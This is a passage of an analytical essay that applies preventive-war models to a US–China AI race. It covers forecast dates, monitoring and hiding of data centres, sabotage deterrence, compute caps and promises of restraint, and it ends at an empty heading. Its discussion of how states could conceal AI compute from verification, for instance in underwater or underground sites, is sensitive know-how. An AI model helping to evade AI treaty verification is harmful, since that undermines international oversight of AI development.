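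The sixth year is about the middle of the ten-year range, yet knowing the exact date delays the strike by five years, while knowing only the range leads to a strike at once. A precise, distant date therefore delays a strike. It also concentrates the danger at the end of the delay, as 1917 did for German planners before the First World War and 1954 did for American planners in the early Cold War. If the date is precise and near, all the danger falls in the current year.

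An exact date can also cause a war that a vague one would have prevented. In the 20-year case, 35 rivals in 100 get past the window before the state acts. If forecasts always gave the state the true year, it would strike all 100. But it would strike the 65 it would have struck anyway after 13 years on average instead of seven. That delay leaves time for a change of leaders or a settlement, so some of the postponed wars would probably never happen.

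### Watching a rival build a weapon

In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe also consider a rival whose chance of getting a new weapon rises each year as its programme matures. A state that already has the weapon knows that the rival is trying to build one, but not when it will succeed. At first, success is so unlikely that even a state determined to keep its monopoly would rather put off the losses of a war. It attacks only when the rival's yearly chance of success becomes high enough.

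In the earlier example, the rival's yearly chance of getting the weapon starts at 2 percent and rises by 2 points a year. The state waits three years and strikes when the chance reaches 8 percent. By then the rival has had about a 12 percent chance of getting the weapon first. Bas and Coe call a rival that does so "lucky", and they think this explains why states that would have fought to stop a new weapon sometimes end up living with it.

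How much the observer can see affects whether and when it attacks. If it could see everything, it would wait to attack until the rival was about to succeed. If it could see nothing, it would have to guess when the rival would succeed from its own experience of building the weapon. A difficult technology can be delayed at many points, so the guess would spread over many years, and perhaps no single year would look dangerous enough to justify a war. A rival therefore has reason to hide its progress even when everyone knows about its programme. Merely claiming to be slow wouldn't help, because a fast rival would make the same claim. A rival that really is slow might invite inspectors to prove it.

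Bas and Coe apply this to the Soviet atomic bomb. In the mid to late 1940s, American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union would most likely test a bomb by 1953, with a small chance that it would do so in 1951 or 1952. It tested one in 1949. The agencies had very little information about the Soviet programme and did not know how far Soviet spies had penetrated the American one. Some analysts also wrongly believed that the United States controlled the supply of the necessary materials. So American leaders may have put off a preventive war, and the expensive preparations for one, because they thought they had years left.

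The evidence also fits other explanations. Historians have argued that the United States held back because its army had demobilised and it had too few bombs, or because Americans would not have accepted an unprovoked attack. Bas and Coe reply that the United States greatly strengthened its forces within two years after 1950 and could have done so earlier. They accept that their model can't show which explanation is right.

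### What better monitoring does

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) divides a rival's nuclear programme into two stages. An observing state would attack if it knew that the rival had reached the second stage, but it learns the rival's stage only in some years. News that the rival is still in the first stage resets the observer's suspicion. In years without news its suspicion grows, and eventually it may attack without evidence, which is a mistake if the rival is still in the first stage.

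Suppose the rival has a 20 percent chance each year of finishing the first stage and, once it has, a 10 percent chance each year of finishing the second, and everyone would know at once if it got the weapon. If there is no such news, an observer puts the chance that the rival is in the second stage at 18 percent after one year, 43 percent after three and 59 percent after five.

The table applies Bas and Coe's formulas to two extreme observers. The impatient one attacks after a single year without news, while the patient one attacks only when it has evidence, so it never attacks by mistake.

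| Yearly chance of learning the rival's stage | Impatient observer: wars in 100 | Of these, mistaken | Patient observer: wars in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98 | 78 | 47 |
| 50% | 97 | 67 | 82 |
| 90% | 93 | 29 | 89 |

Better monitoring mostly reassures the impatient observer, which would otherwise attack rivals that had made little progress. It makes the patient observer more likely to attack, because it catches rivals that would have finished their weapons undetected, and it makes those wars start earlier. The rival's second stage lasts about five years on average before war or success ends it when the chance of news is 10 percent, and about one year when the chance is 90 percent.

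In the full model, the observer chooses how long to wait, and it will usually wait longer if it expects better information. Bas and Coe find that better monitoring generally leads to fewer mistaken wars but more wars overall, with fewer rivals getting the weapon. If the observer has poor intelligence and little patience, however, better monitoring may lead to fewer wars and more successful programmes. Bas and Coe rely partly on computer simulations for the general result, because the general case has no simple proof.

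There is some evidence that estimated dates affect governments' decisions. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* (2017) summarises the paper's test on 219 cases of states pursuing nuclear weapons. The likelihood of a preventive attack was about 6 percent when a potential attacker thought the programme was less than four years from success, compared with 1.9 percent when it thought success was further off. Governments were also more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack when they thought success was near.

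Even a near date seldom led to an attack. The comparison also rests on few attacks and some guesswork, because Bas and Coe mostly had to substitute American estimates for those of other potential attackers. Intelligence agencies tend to watch hostile states more closely than friendly ones, so hostility may explain part of the difference. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if governments put off attacks until a deadline approaches.

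### When forecasters revise the date

A government that plans a strike around a forecast date has to reconsider its plan whenever the forecast changes. It can wait longer and lose nothing if the date moves later, but it may no longer have time to prepare if the date moves earlier. The American build-up after 1950 took two years. A government that needed as long, and learned that its deadline was one year away instead of five, would have to attack before it was ready or not attack at all.

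Once the deadline is close, the chance that it will move is a weak reason to delay a strike. Suppose a state's last chance to strike is at the end of this year, unless the forecast date turns out to be two years too early. Waiting gains 0.3 this year and another 0.6 if the deadline moves, but loses 4 if it does not. The state should wait only if it is more than 80 percent sure that the deadline will move. A government that has seen several forecast deadlines prove too early might be that sure even when the latest forecast is correct.

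Frequent revisions also make a distant date less reassuring. If forecasters have moved a date by several years in one year, a government can't treat their latest date as exact. In the example, a forecast of "the sixth year" that could easily be wrong by five years either way is much like the ten-year range, which leads to an immediate strike. Published AGI forecasts are at least that uncertain, with recent central dates running from 2032 to 2050. But if the plausible range stretches over decades, no single year looks very dangerous, and the government waits.

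A small revision to the forecast may not change the government's plans. In Bas and Coe's second model, if the rival's last stage becomes slightly easier, the observer waits just as long, and the rival is more likely to finish first. If the last stage becomes much easier, the observer generally attacks sooner, usually by enough that the rival becomes less likely to get the weapon. By analogy, forecasters who shortened their AI timelines a little every year might not alarm a rival government, but announcing the same total change at once could make it bring an attack forward.

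Revised forecasts may also prompt governments to reconsider their policy. Bas and Coe think a government that has decided to tolerate a rival's programme will turn to other matters until some time has passed or new intelligence has arrived, because reviewing the policy takes effort. In one of their examples, the United States and Israel thought from 2003 to early 2005 that Iran was within four years of a nuclear weapon. New developments in 2005 apparently led the United States to push the date back to at least 2010, so Iran no longer counted among the countries close to a weapon. A dramatic new AI forecast could prompt a review just as new intelligence does, even if nothing had changed in the rival's laboratories.

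### Whether anyone would recognise the moment

In both models the observer knows what to watch for, because a state either has the weapon or does not. With AI, the decisive moment may be hard to identify even afterwards. Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* describes the threshold to AGI as "unknown, potentially unknowable". Delaney also sees no single threshold for superintelligence that would give the United States supremacy if it got there a week before China, and he thinks the size of the gap between them matters. So a planner with a perfect forecast of when AGI will arrive would still not know when the strike window closes. A country might become too strong to attack before it had AGI, or remain vulnerable for years afterwards if its rival could copy its models.

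The most obvious warning sign is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up AI research, but Delaney thinks even this would be gradual. He thinks a sudden jump is possible but would be surprising, given how steady progress has been.

A fast final stage would make the timing even harder. Suppose the rival's chance of finishing the second stage is 50 percent a year instead of 10, and the observer has an even chance each year of learning the rival's stage. An observer that waits for evidence will be too late 67 times in 100, compared with 18 when the second stage is slow. The observer also learns less from a lack of evidence. If the rival has only a 10 percent chance of finishing the first stage each year, the observer's suspicion that it has reached the second never rises above 11 percent, because a rival that had reached it would probably have finished by now. The observer would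 therefore have to attack during the first stage, when it has little reason to think the danger is near, or accept a large risk of being too late.

In *Arms Diffusion and War*, the observer can follow its rival's progress partly because it has built the weapon itself and knows the steps. A state that already had AGI could watch its rival for the same steps and might time an attack fairly well, while a state that was behind would be looking for signs of something it had never seen. This may be another reason Burdette and Demelash worry more about a state defending its monopoly.

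A state that is behind might also be slow to act. Delaney says that missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are so far outside current norms that China would have to radically rethink its foreign and military policy, and might not do so in time. He suggests that supporters of mutual assured AI malfunction write contingency plans for such crises, so that leaders have better options if they suddenly decide to stop a rival. With these plans, a government would also need less warning, so it could safely wait longer before deciding.

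A state gains less by delaying deniable sabotage than by delaying an open attack, because much of the benefit of waiting comes from putting off the losses of war, and sabotage brings few losses. If each year's delay is worth 0.05 units instead of 0.3, a yearly risk above 1.25 percent is enough for the state to act now. The state may therefore begin sabotage long before any forecast date, while it puts off an open attack or never makes one. Bas and Coe leave limited attacks out of their first model for simplicity, but they note that a state might have to repeat such attacks.

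### Whether hardened data centres close the window early

A country can lose its chance to strike before AI makes its rival stronger, because the rival can protect the targets. Delaney thinks the United States might keep developing AI despite attacks by moving it to hardened underground data centres, or by distributed training, which spreads the training of a model over several sites. If the rival will finish doing this in three years, the country has only three years to strike, even if AGI is forecast to be ten years away.

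Suppose a successful strike would be worth 4 units to the declining state, and hardening the data centres lowers its chance of success by 10 percentage points a year. The state then loses 0.4 units by waiting a year, just as it did when the window had a 10 percent chance of closing, so it strikes now. If hardening lowers the chance by only 5 points a year, it waits. Rapid, visible hardening may therefore provoke an attack, while slower hardening gives the state less reason to hurry but leaves the data centres exposed for longer.

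The timing of a strike also depends on what the rival believes about AI. If it sees only an even chance that AI will make the other country dominant, a successful strike is worth 2 units to it on average. Construction that lowers the chance of success by 10 points a year then reduces the expected value of a strike by only 0.2 units a year, so the rival waits. By this reasoning, a leading country should protect its data centres early, while its rivals still doubt the forecasts. Once they are convinced, the same construction could lead them to strike before it is finished.

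## Whether the rising state chooses the shift and whether its rival can see it

In most of the examples so far, the rising state has no control over whether the declining state's power falls. But a government chooses to harden its data centres, and it may also have chosen to build the AI inside them. A rising state that can choose whether to rise has to consider how its rival will react. This can reverse the earlier result that telling two worried governments about a coming shift makes war more likely.

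### Shifts that happen and shifts that states choose

A country whose population grows faster than its neighbour's will probably become stronger. Its government did not choose this shift and could do little to stop it if the neighbour threatened war. The neighbour can only attack now or accept the result. Fearon's model fits this situation.

Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that theories of preventive war usually deal with power shifts caused by economic growth, whereas most large and rapid shifts come from military investments. A government can cancel a weapons programme it is paying for, so a rival's threat to attack might prevent such a shift without an attack.

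A shift that nobody chose can also be hard to foresee. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than in models where states know future shifts in advance. A better forecast of population or economic growth would reduce that uncertainty, but the rising state still could not cancel the shift.

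### Debs and Monteiro's model

The model has two periods. In the first, the rising state decides whether to invest in new military capabilities, which will not be ready until the second. This delay gives the declining state a chance to attack before the balance of power changes.

The declining state sees only a report of the rising state's decision, which reveals an investment with some probability and otherwise shows nothing. A report of an investment is therefore always right, but a blank report may mean either that there is no investment or that the declining state's spies missed it. The declining state then attacks or proposes a division of the unit at stake in the current period. An attack destroys the investment, so the balance of power does not change.

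The earlier numbers fit this model with small changes. The declining state's share of the future falls from 0.6 to 0.1 only if the rising state invests and the declining state does not attack. The investment is therefore worth 2 to the rising state, and the declining state loses the same amount. Suppose the investment costs 0.4, and an attack leaves the declining state with 0.1 of today's unit instead of 0.6, a loss of 0.5.

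Debs and Monteiro (2016), in a corrected appendix to the article, give the exact conditions for peace. Let $w_T(0)$ and $w_T(1)$ be the rising state's share without and with the new capabilities, $w_D(0)$ what the declining state gets from today's unit by attacking, $k$ the cost of the investment, $p_s$ the chance that the declining state sees it, and $\delta$ the weight of the future, which is 4 here. The value of the investment is

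$$E = \delta\,[w_T(1) - w_T(0)].$$

Peace is certain if any one of these conditions holds:

$$E \le k, \qquad E \le 1 - w_T(0) - w_D(0), \qquad (1 - p_s)E \le k.$$

Under the first condition, the investment is not worth its cost, so the rising state does not make it. Under the second, the shift is too small to justify a war, so the declining state accepts it. Under the third, the declining state would attack if it saw an investment, and it is likely enough to see one that investing would be a waste of money.

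In the example, $E$ is 2, the investment costs 0.4 and the war costs 0.5, so the first two conditions fail. The third holds if the declining state would see at least 80 percent of investments, and it always holds with perfect visibility. In Fearon's model, a fall from 0.6 to 0.1 caused a war whenever both states knew it was coming. Here the fall never happens, because the rising state knows its rival would see the investment and attack.

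Bas and Coe found that better monitoring usually led to more wars, but the rival in their model already had a programme under way. Better monitoring can deter a rival that has not yet started one.

But the declining state's threat has to be believable. If war cost it more than 2, it would not attack even if it saw everything, so the rising state could build in the open. Open war between nuclear powers would probably cost that much, so a believable threat would have to start with sabotage, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose. A smaller expected shift requires less visibility. If the investment were worth only 1, the declining state would need to see just 60 percent of investments. So a forecast that AI will be more decisive raises the share of investments the declining state must see to keep the peace.

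### Why hidden programmes lead to attacks on states that are not arming

Suppose the declining state would see only half of all investments. If it attacked only when it saw one, the rising state would invest, because an even chance of gaining 2 is worth far more than the 0.4 it would spend. But if the declining state expected this, it would attack even when it saw no investment, and then investing would be pointless, so neither side can settle on a predictable policy.

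In the equilibrium, each state acts just often enough to make the other's two options equally good. An attack is worth 2.5 to the declining state. Peace is worth 3 minus twice the probability that it has missed a programme, so attack and peace are worth the same when that probability is 25 percent. The rising state invests 40 percent of the time, which makes the probability 25 percent after a clean report. The declining state attacks after 60 percent of clean reports, so the rising state does equally well whether or not it invests.

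In 100 such rivalries, the declining state detects 20 programmes and attacks all of them. It also attacks in 48 cases where it detects no programme, and in 36 of those there is none. The table uses Debs and Monteiro's formulas to show how the outcome changes with visibility.

| Chance of seeing an investment | Rising state invests | Chance of war | Share of wars that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
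| 0% | 25% | 80% | 75% |
| 50% | 40% | 68% | 53% |
| 70% | 53% | 58% | 27% |
| 79% | 61% | 51% | 4% |
| 80% or more | Never | None | None |

Better visibility reduces both the number of wars and the share that are mistaken. It also makes the rising state invest more often until visibility reaches 80 percent, because a clean report reassures the rival more as its spies improve, and the rising state takes advantage of that. The sudden drop to zero at that point comes from assuming that both governments know every number exactly. With real governments, the change would be more gradual. The chances of war are high because the example makes both investing and attacking attractive.

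Debs and Monteiro argue that the theory explains the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, and also why powerful states may attack weaker ones on ambiguous evidence.

The model leaves out false alarms, which makes it optimistic in one respect. A harmless AI project can look threatening. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service.

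Even a few false alarms undermine the peaceful outcome. If the declining state were sure that its threat had worked, it would dismiss every alarm as false. The rising state could then invest without being attacked, so the declining state can't be sure that the threat worked. Suppose the declining state detects 90 percent of investments but also gets an alarm in 10 percent of cases where the rising state has not invested. There would be no wars without the false alarms, but with them the chance of war is about 11 percent, and in three quarters of those wars the rising state had not invested.

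### Why better weapons make such mistakes likelier

Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against rivals that are not arming. They get this result by extending the model to an endless series of periods, where a strike stops the rival from investing for a certain number of periods before it can try again.

The next table applies their formulas to the same example, with each period worth 80 percent as much as the one before. The declining state again sees half of all investments.

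| How long a strike prevents investment | Rising state invests in a given period | Chance of war in that period | Share of wars that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| One later period | 48% | 70% | 45% |
| Three later periods | 23% | 65% | 72% |
| Permanently | 12% | 62% | 85% |

The declining state will make a more effective strike on weaker suspicion, so the rising state has to invest less often to keep it from attacking after every clean report. But the declining state still attacks after 60 percent of clean reports, however effective its strikes are, because it takes that much risk to discourage the rising state from investing. So fewer of the states it attacks after clean reports have actually invested. When a strike's effect is permanent rather than lasting for only one later period, the chance of war in a given period is slightly lower, but 53 in 100 rising states are attacked by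 mistake instead of 31.

The table assumes that the declining state doesn't pay its rival to stay unarmed. Such payments could prevent these wars if a strike's effects last one or three periods, but not if the effects are permanent, because the declining state would then do better by attacking than by paying.

This also matters for sabotage. Critics of mutual assured AI malfunction doubt that sabotage would delay a rival for long. If it can cause a long delay, the threat of sabotage will be more frightening, but states will also have less reason to wait for good evidence before carrying it out.

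### Who decides how much AI a country builds

A government has more choice over AI progress than over population growth, but less than over a weapons programme. It could cancel its own AI projects, but private companies do much of the work, and they build data centres because they expect customers to pay for them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, estimates in *AI data centers* that investment in American computing infrastructure was 1.4 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share. It also expected the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

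A rival's threat of attack may do little to restrain this investment. A company considers its own profits and may assume that its government will deal with foreign threats. The government could order companies to stop, but it would give up a large source of growth. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, describes MAIM as a strategy in which a state limits AI development at home and threatens sabotage to make its rivals do the same. So the United States would have to restrain American companies as well as deter Chinese ones.

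Commercial income also weakens deterrence in the model. If attacked, the rising state loses only what it spent on the investment, because it gets as much from fighting as it would have got from today's bargain. If customers have already paid for most of a data centre, the state has less to lose. If the net cost of investing fell from 0.4 to 0.1, the declining state would have to see 95 percent of investments, instead of 80 percent, to deter investment. If the data centre paid for itself completely, the declining state would have to see every investment.

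This calculation leaves out deaths and other damage, which would make a real government more cautious. The threat may also affect governments differently. AI Frontiers points out that leading Chinese companies have close ties to their government and must assist it at any time. Chinese leaders might therefore stop a project more easily than American leaders could, although the same ties could help them conceal one.

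A government could still restrict the parts of the programme that matter most to a rival, such as the largest training runs or the military use of the resulting models, and leave ordinary commercial data centres alone. A threat aimed at those decisions would be more likely to work than a demand that a whole industry stop growing. But the rival would then need to tell a dangerous training run from a data centre serving customers, which is much harder than counting data centres.

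### What outsiders can see

Large data centres are easy to find. Epoch AI finds them through company announcements, news reports and satellite images. Its *Methodology* explains how it then estimates each site's power and computing capacity from building permits, company disclosures and the size of the cooling equipment. The first version of its database, described in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, covered 13 American sites and about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years, so a watching rival would usually know about them before they opened.

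Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites covered are Chinese because open sources reveal less about China, and that the count therefore does not show where companies are building. Intelligence agencies presumably see more.

Larger data centres are harder for a state to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, measure facilities in H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia AI chip. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 needs only the sort of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and a site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. One satellite-image classifier they cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

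A determined state could hide large AI computing sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but they can't rule out hidden clusters of between 10,000 and 100,000. Public data show which companies own 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the rest can also be traced, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

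In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. A state could watch its rival's power grid for a load that large, but the rival might be able to generate that much power covertly, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce more. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) suggest also using inspections and the records of companies that supply data centres, but think that well-hidden sites with strong security would be hard to find with these methods.

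Even a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have less than a tenth of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That comparison is based on Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. A secret project would therefore probably need better algorithms or stolen models to overtake its rivals. But the computing power needed for a given capability falls as algorithms improve, so smaller clusters, which are easier to hide, will matter more over time.

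Algorithms are much harder to observe. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations, according to reporting that AI Frontiers quotes. DeepSeek had needed much less infrastructure than American developers, so an outsider who looked only at its chips would have underestimated its progress. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* disputes the common assumption that great powers will see the scale and speed of each other's AI progress clearly enough to recognise the critical threshold before superintelligence arrives.

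Knowing how many chips a country has also doesn't show what it uses them for. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't know how China uses its computing power without something like the checks banks run on their customers. Models that a company has trained but not released are even harder to assess, because a rival may have no evidence of what they can do unless it has a spy in the company.

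### Forecasting a known programme and finding a hidden one

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Horinger site will grow from 81,000 H100-equivalents to 141,000 by the first quarter of 2028, and that its power capacity will double to 351 megawatts. An intelligence agency could check this forecast as the buildings went up.

Epoch AI also expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Huawei's total computing output would therefore rise from roughly half a percent of Nvidia's to one percent. Such a forecast might calm a government in Washington that had only heard that China was catching up quickly, but it might also alarm one in Beijing that had hoped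 to catch up.

Forecasts like these can make a threat more effective. A government that can see where a rival's programme is heading can object before it gets there, and the rival can work out which steps would be too dangerous to take. Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that no superpower would let a rival's lead in AI become insurmountable, but a superpower could only prevent this if it saw the lead growing in time. MIRI doubts that it would, because MIRI thinks red lines for AI development are unclear and impossible to monitor.

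The Horinger forecast used satellite images, so someone had to find the site first. Spies, power records and chip sales can help show whether a rival has a hidden programme, but better estimates of how AI will progress can't. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a forecast of where AI leads changes $E$, the value of the investment, while a search for hidden programmes changes $p_s$, the chance of seeing one.

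Improving the forecast of where AI leads can cause a war if the declining state doesn't also get better at seeing its rival's investments. Suppose both governments think AI will add little to military power, so the investment is worth only 0.3 but costs 0.4. The rising state does not invest, and there is no war however little the declining state can see. Then a forecast that both governments trust persuades them that the investment is worth 2. If the declining state would see at least 80 percent of investments, the threat of attack deters the rising state from investing, and there is still no war. If it would see only half, the chance of war rises from zero to 68 percent.

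By this reasoning, it would be safer if governments got better at finding hidden AI projects before they became convinced that AI will decide who dominates. The missile gap is a partial example of the opposite order, because the alarming forecasts came years before the reconnaissance satellites.

### Hiding and hardening

A threat of attack also gives the rising state a reason to make its programme harder to see. Suppose the declining state would normally detect 90 percent of investments, which deters the rising state from investing. The rising state then finds that it can cut the detection rate to 50 percent by spending another 0.3. If the declining state trusted reports that showed no investment, the rising state would have an even chance of gaining 2 for a total cost of 0.7, so secrecy would be worth the money. But the declining state can work this out too, so it would no longer trust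 those reports, and the chance of war rises from zero to 44 percent. The declining state might then attack a rising state that had not invested, because that state could have hidden an investment.

If hiding cost an extra 0.6 or more, it would no longer be worthwhile, and the threat of attack would again be enough to keep the peace. That is a reason to make concealment expensive, for instance by tracking chips from the factory. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could technically train a large model on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, but repairs would be very difficult, and the project would make sense only for an operator who cared more about concealment than about cost or performance. Underground sites, such as old mines, would be easier to maintain. A government might accept these costs if it expected its rival to attack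 any large AI project it could find, but it would have no reason to otherwise.

The rising state might also lie about its strength. The Soviet Union exaggerated its missile force when it was behind, but AI Frontiers predicts that a state close to superintelligence would understate its progress to avoid sabotage by its rivals. It could publish weak models while keeping better ones secret.

Hardening does not depend on secrecy. In the example, a strike that is certain to succeed saves the declining state 2 units and costs 0.5, so a strike is worth making if it has at least a 25 percent chance of success. Once hardening lowers the chance below 25 percent, the rising state can build openly without war, and the declining state can no longer prevent the shift.

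Whether the rising state hides its sites or hardens them against attack affects what its rival can learn. A state that relies on hardened sites can let outsiders count its chips and data centres. One that relies on secrecy has to keep inspectors away from anything that might lead them to its hidden sites, including power records and chip sales. Even a state with nothing to hide would find it much easier to show inspectors a data centre than to prove that it had no others.

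## Whether a shared forecast can produce a settlement

Suppose inspectors could count every large AI site in both countries, and both governments believed the same forecast, in which the declining state's share of the future falls from 0.6 to 0.1. They would still need a deal both could accept. In Fearon's model they can divide only today's unit, which is too small to make up for the fall. But they might also bargain over how far the share falls.

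### Bargaining over power

Thomas Chadefaux asked in *Bargaining over Power* (2011) why a rising state that fears an attack doesn't agree to rise less. States have sometimes agreed to this, for instance by demilitarising a border zone or giving up a weapons programme. He showed that when two fully informed states can negotiate over the sources of their power, a coming shift never leads to war.

In the running example, war is worth 2.5 units to the declining state and 1.5 to the rising state, if each loses 0.5 by fighting. If the rising state accepts a verified cap on its AI programme that holds its rival's future share at 0.4 instead of 0.1, that future is worth 1.6 to the declining state. If the rising state also concedes 0.9 of today's unit, the declining state gets 2.5, as much as it expects from war, and the rising state gets 2.5 instead of the 1.5 it expects from war. Conceding 0.95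 would leave both better off than fighting. The rising state should accept such a cap even if it also lost almost 1 unit of economic growth.

The two governments need a forecast to set the cap, because they would have to agree on how much computing power, or which capabilities, would leave the declining state with 0.4. If they are slightly wrong and the cap would leave it only 0.35, it would need 1.1 units today to stay at peace, but only one is available. The cap would also go out of date, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips.

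Chadefaux concluded that such bargaining fails only when it is impossible or its drawbacks are too great, and his reasons apply readily to AI. A country that limits its AI programme to reassure one rival also weakens itself against the others. Its companies and voters may object. The models that would strengthen its army would also help its hospitals and factories, so it can't easily give up the military use and keep the civilian one.

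Fearon studied a related problem in a 1996 working paper, *Bargaining over Objects That Influence Future Bargaining Power*. If two states are dividing territory that affects who would win a war, each concession weakens the state that makes it and exposes it to further demands. He found that the weakening state may still prefer to concede in small steps, and that war becomes a danger when a single concession would shift power abruptly. Chips and access to AI models are concessions of this kind, because a rising state that handed some over would compensate its rival today and also make it stronger later.

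### Who would enforce the cap

Once the declining state had accepted the concession and let its chance to strike pass, the rising state could gain 1.2 units by abandoning the cap. A forecast shows how tight the cap has to be, but the declining state still needs some way to punish a breach.

The declining state's own threat of war might be enough to enforce the cap. If it sees a breach while its chance of winning is still 0.4, fighting at once is worth 1.5 to it ($5 \times 0.4 - 0.5$). Accepting the breach is worth at most 1.4, even if the rising state hands over the whole of that period's unit. The declining state would therefore fight, so the rising state respects the cap, which gives it 3 units rather than the 2.5 it would get from war. If the cap instead held the declining state's chance of winning at 0.375, fighting would be worth slightly less to that state than the most it could get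 by accepting the breach. The rising state could then break the cap and offer its rival enough to avoid war.

| Cost of war to the declining state | Smallest share that prevents war today | Smallest share it could defend by threatening war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 1.5 | 0.125 | 0.58 |

As the cost of war rises, the declining state needs less protection to stay at peace, but it needs more power later to make its threat of war believable. At a cost of 2, it would have to keep a 0.68 share of power, which is more than it has today. Nuclear rivals therefore probably could not enforce a cap by threatening open war, and would need a threat that would do them less damage to carry out, such as sabotage.

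### Promises of restraint

A rising state that won't limit its power might promise not to abuse it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could make such a promise believable. They consider a narrow promise never to "trample" another country, meaning to use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten its survival. They think AI may never give anyone such an advantage, but they worry that rivals who expect the United States to gain one might attack.

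They see two main difficulties. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty large enough to restrain the United States today might look trivial once AI had made the country far richer. The second, the type shift problem, is that intentions change. A new president may be more aggressive than the last, and a leader who made the promise sincerely may reconsider once dominance is within reach.

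A public commitment would put the United States' reputation at stake. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant United States would depend less on other countries' goodwill. Spending a large sum in advance to show sincerity would work even worse, because a government that planned to coerce its rivals would have the most to gain from avoiding an attack in the meantime and would willingly pay.

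Their appendix makes the argument with a small game. One state will become dominant and is either restrained or aggressive, but its rival can't tell which. It sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to attack. If dominance is worth $V_D$ to an aggressive government and breaking the promise would cost it $m$, the promise holds only if

$$m \ge V_D.$$

Both kinds of government send the signal, so it reveals nothing about their intentions. It works by making it unprofitable to break the promise. (The signal can separate the two if an aggressive government would rather fight now than hold an advantage it could never use, and if the penalty is larger still.)

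In the running example, the rising state must promise the declining state a share of at least 0.375 instead of 0.1. It would gain 1.1 units by breaking that promise, so the penalty for doing so must be at least 1.1 units. The penalty could not come out of today's unit, because that unit is too small and the rising state would already be giving it away.

One way around this is collateral that its owner can still use. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The United States might try to take them back by force, but it would have to do so at the same time as it attacked its rival. The collateral also has to remain valuable, and chips that are worth a great deal now might matter little to a country that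 later has many more of them.

They also work out how much risk of a change of heart a rival would accept. Suppose a restrained government has a probability $p$ of becoming aggressive before it is dominant, and would then break its promise. If the rival would lose $c$ by attacking now and $V_B$ by being trampled, it stays at peace only if

$$p \le \frac{c}{V_B}.$$

A rival that thinks war would be half as bad as betrayal will accept up to a 50 percent chance of betrayal. If it thinks war would be a twentieth as bad, it will accept up to 5 percent. Nuclear weapons make war worse, which raises $c$, so the rival will accept weaker promises. The limit on risk matters only while the penalty for breaking the promise is smaller than the gains from dominance, because a larger penalty would restrain even an aggressive government.

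### Guarantees that remove the option

The United States could also try to make trampling impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build AI systems that lack the dangerous capabilities, or that refuse to use them no matter who asks. Delaney's suggestion about the specifications for AI models' behaviour would be such a guarantee if models reliably followed their specifications, but developers can't yet ensure that they do. Rivals would also have to believe that the known systems were safe and that no secret ones existed. Even a harmless research model might invent something with military uses, or help build a successor without the safeguard.

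Weapons could carry similar limits. "Active shields" would fire only in response to an attack, though an operator might feed its own weapons false signs of one. A geographic limit, which stops a missile from working inside a rival's airspace, would be harder to trick because it depends only on the missile's location. A country could also rig some of its own assets, such as military data centres, to shut down if it struck first. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the UN Security Council voted to keep them suspended.

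Their nearer-term proposals are more ordinary, and they don't expect any one proposal to be enough alone. For example, Congress could require consultation before a first strike, but it would have to word the law carefully. A 2014 bill on war powers applied to combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an attack with AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and end within hours.

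Some of these measures, though meant to reassure a rival, could alarm it. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for AI-derived weapons might suggest that the United States expects to have such weapons soon.

### How certainty makes reassurance harder

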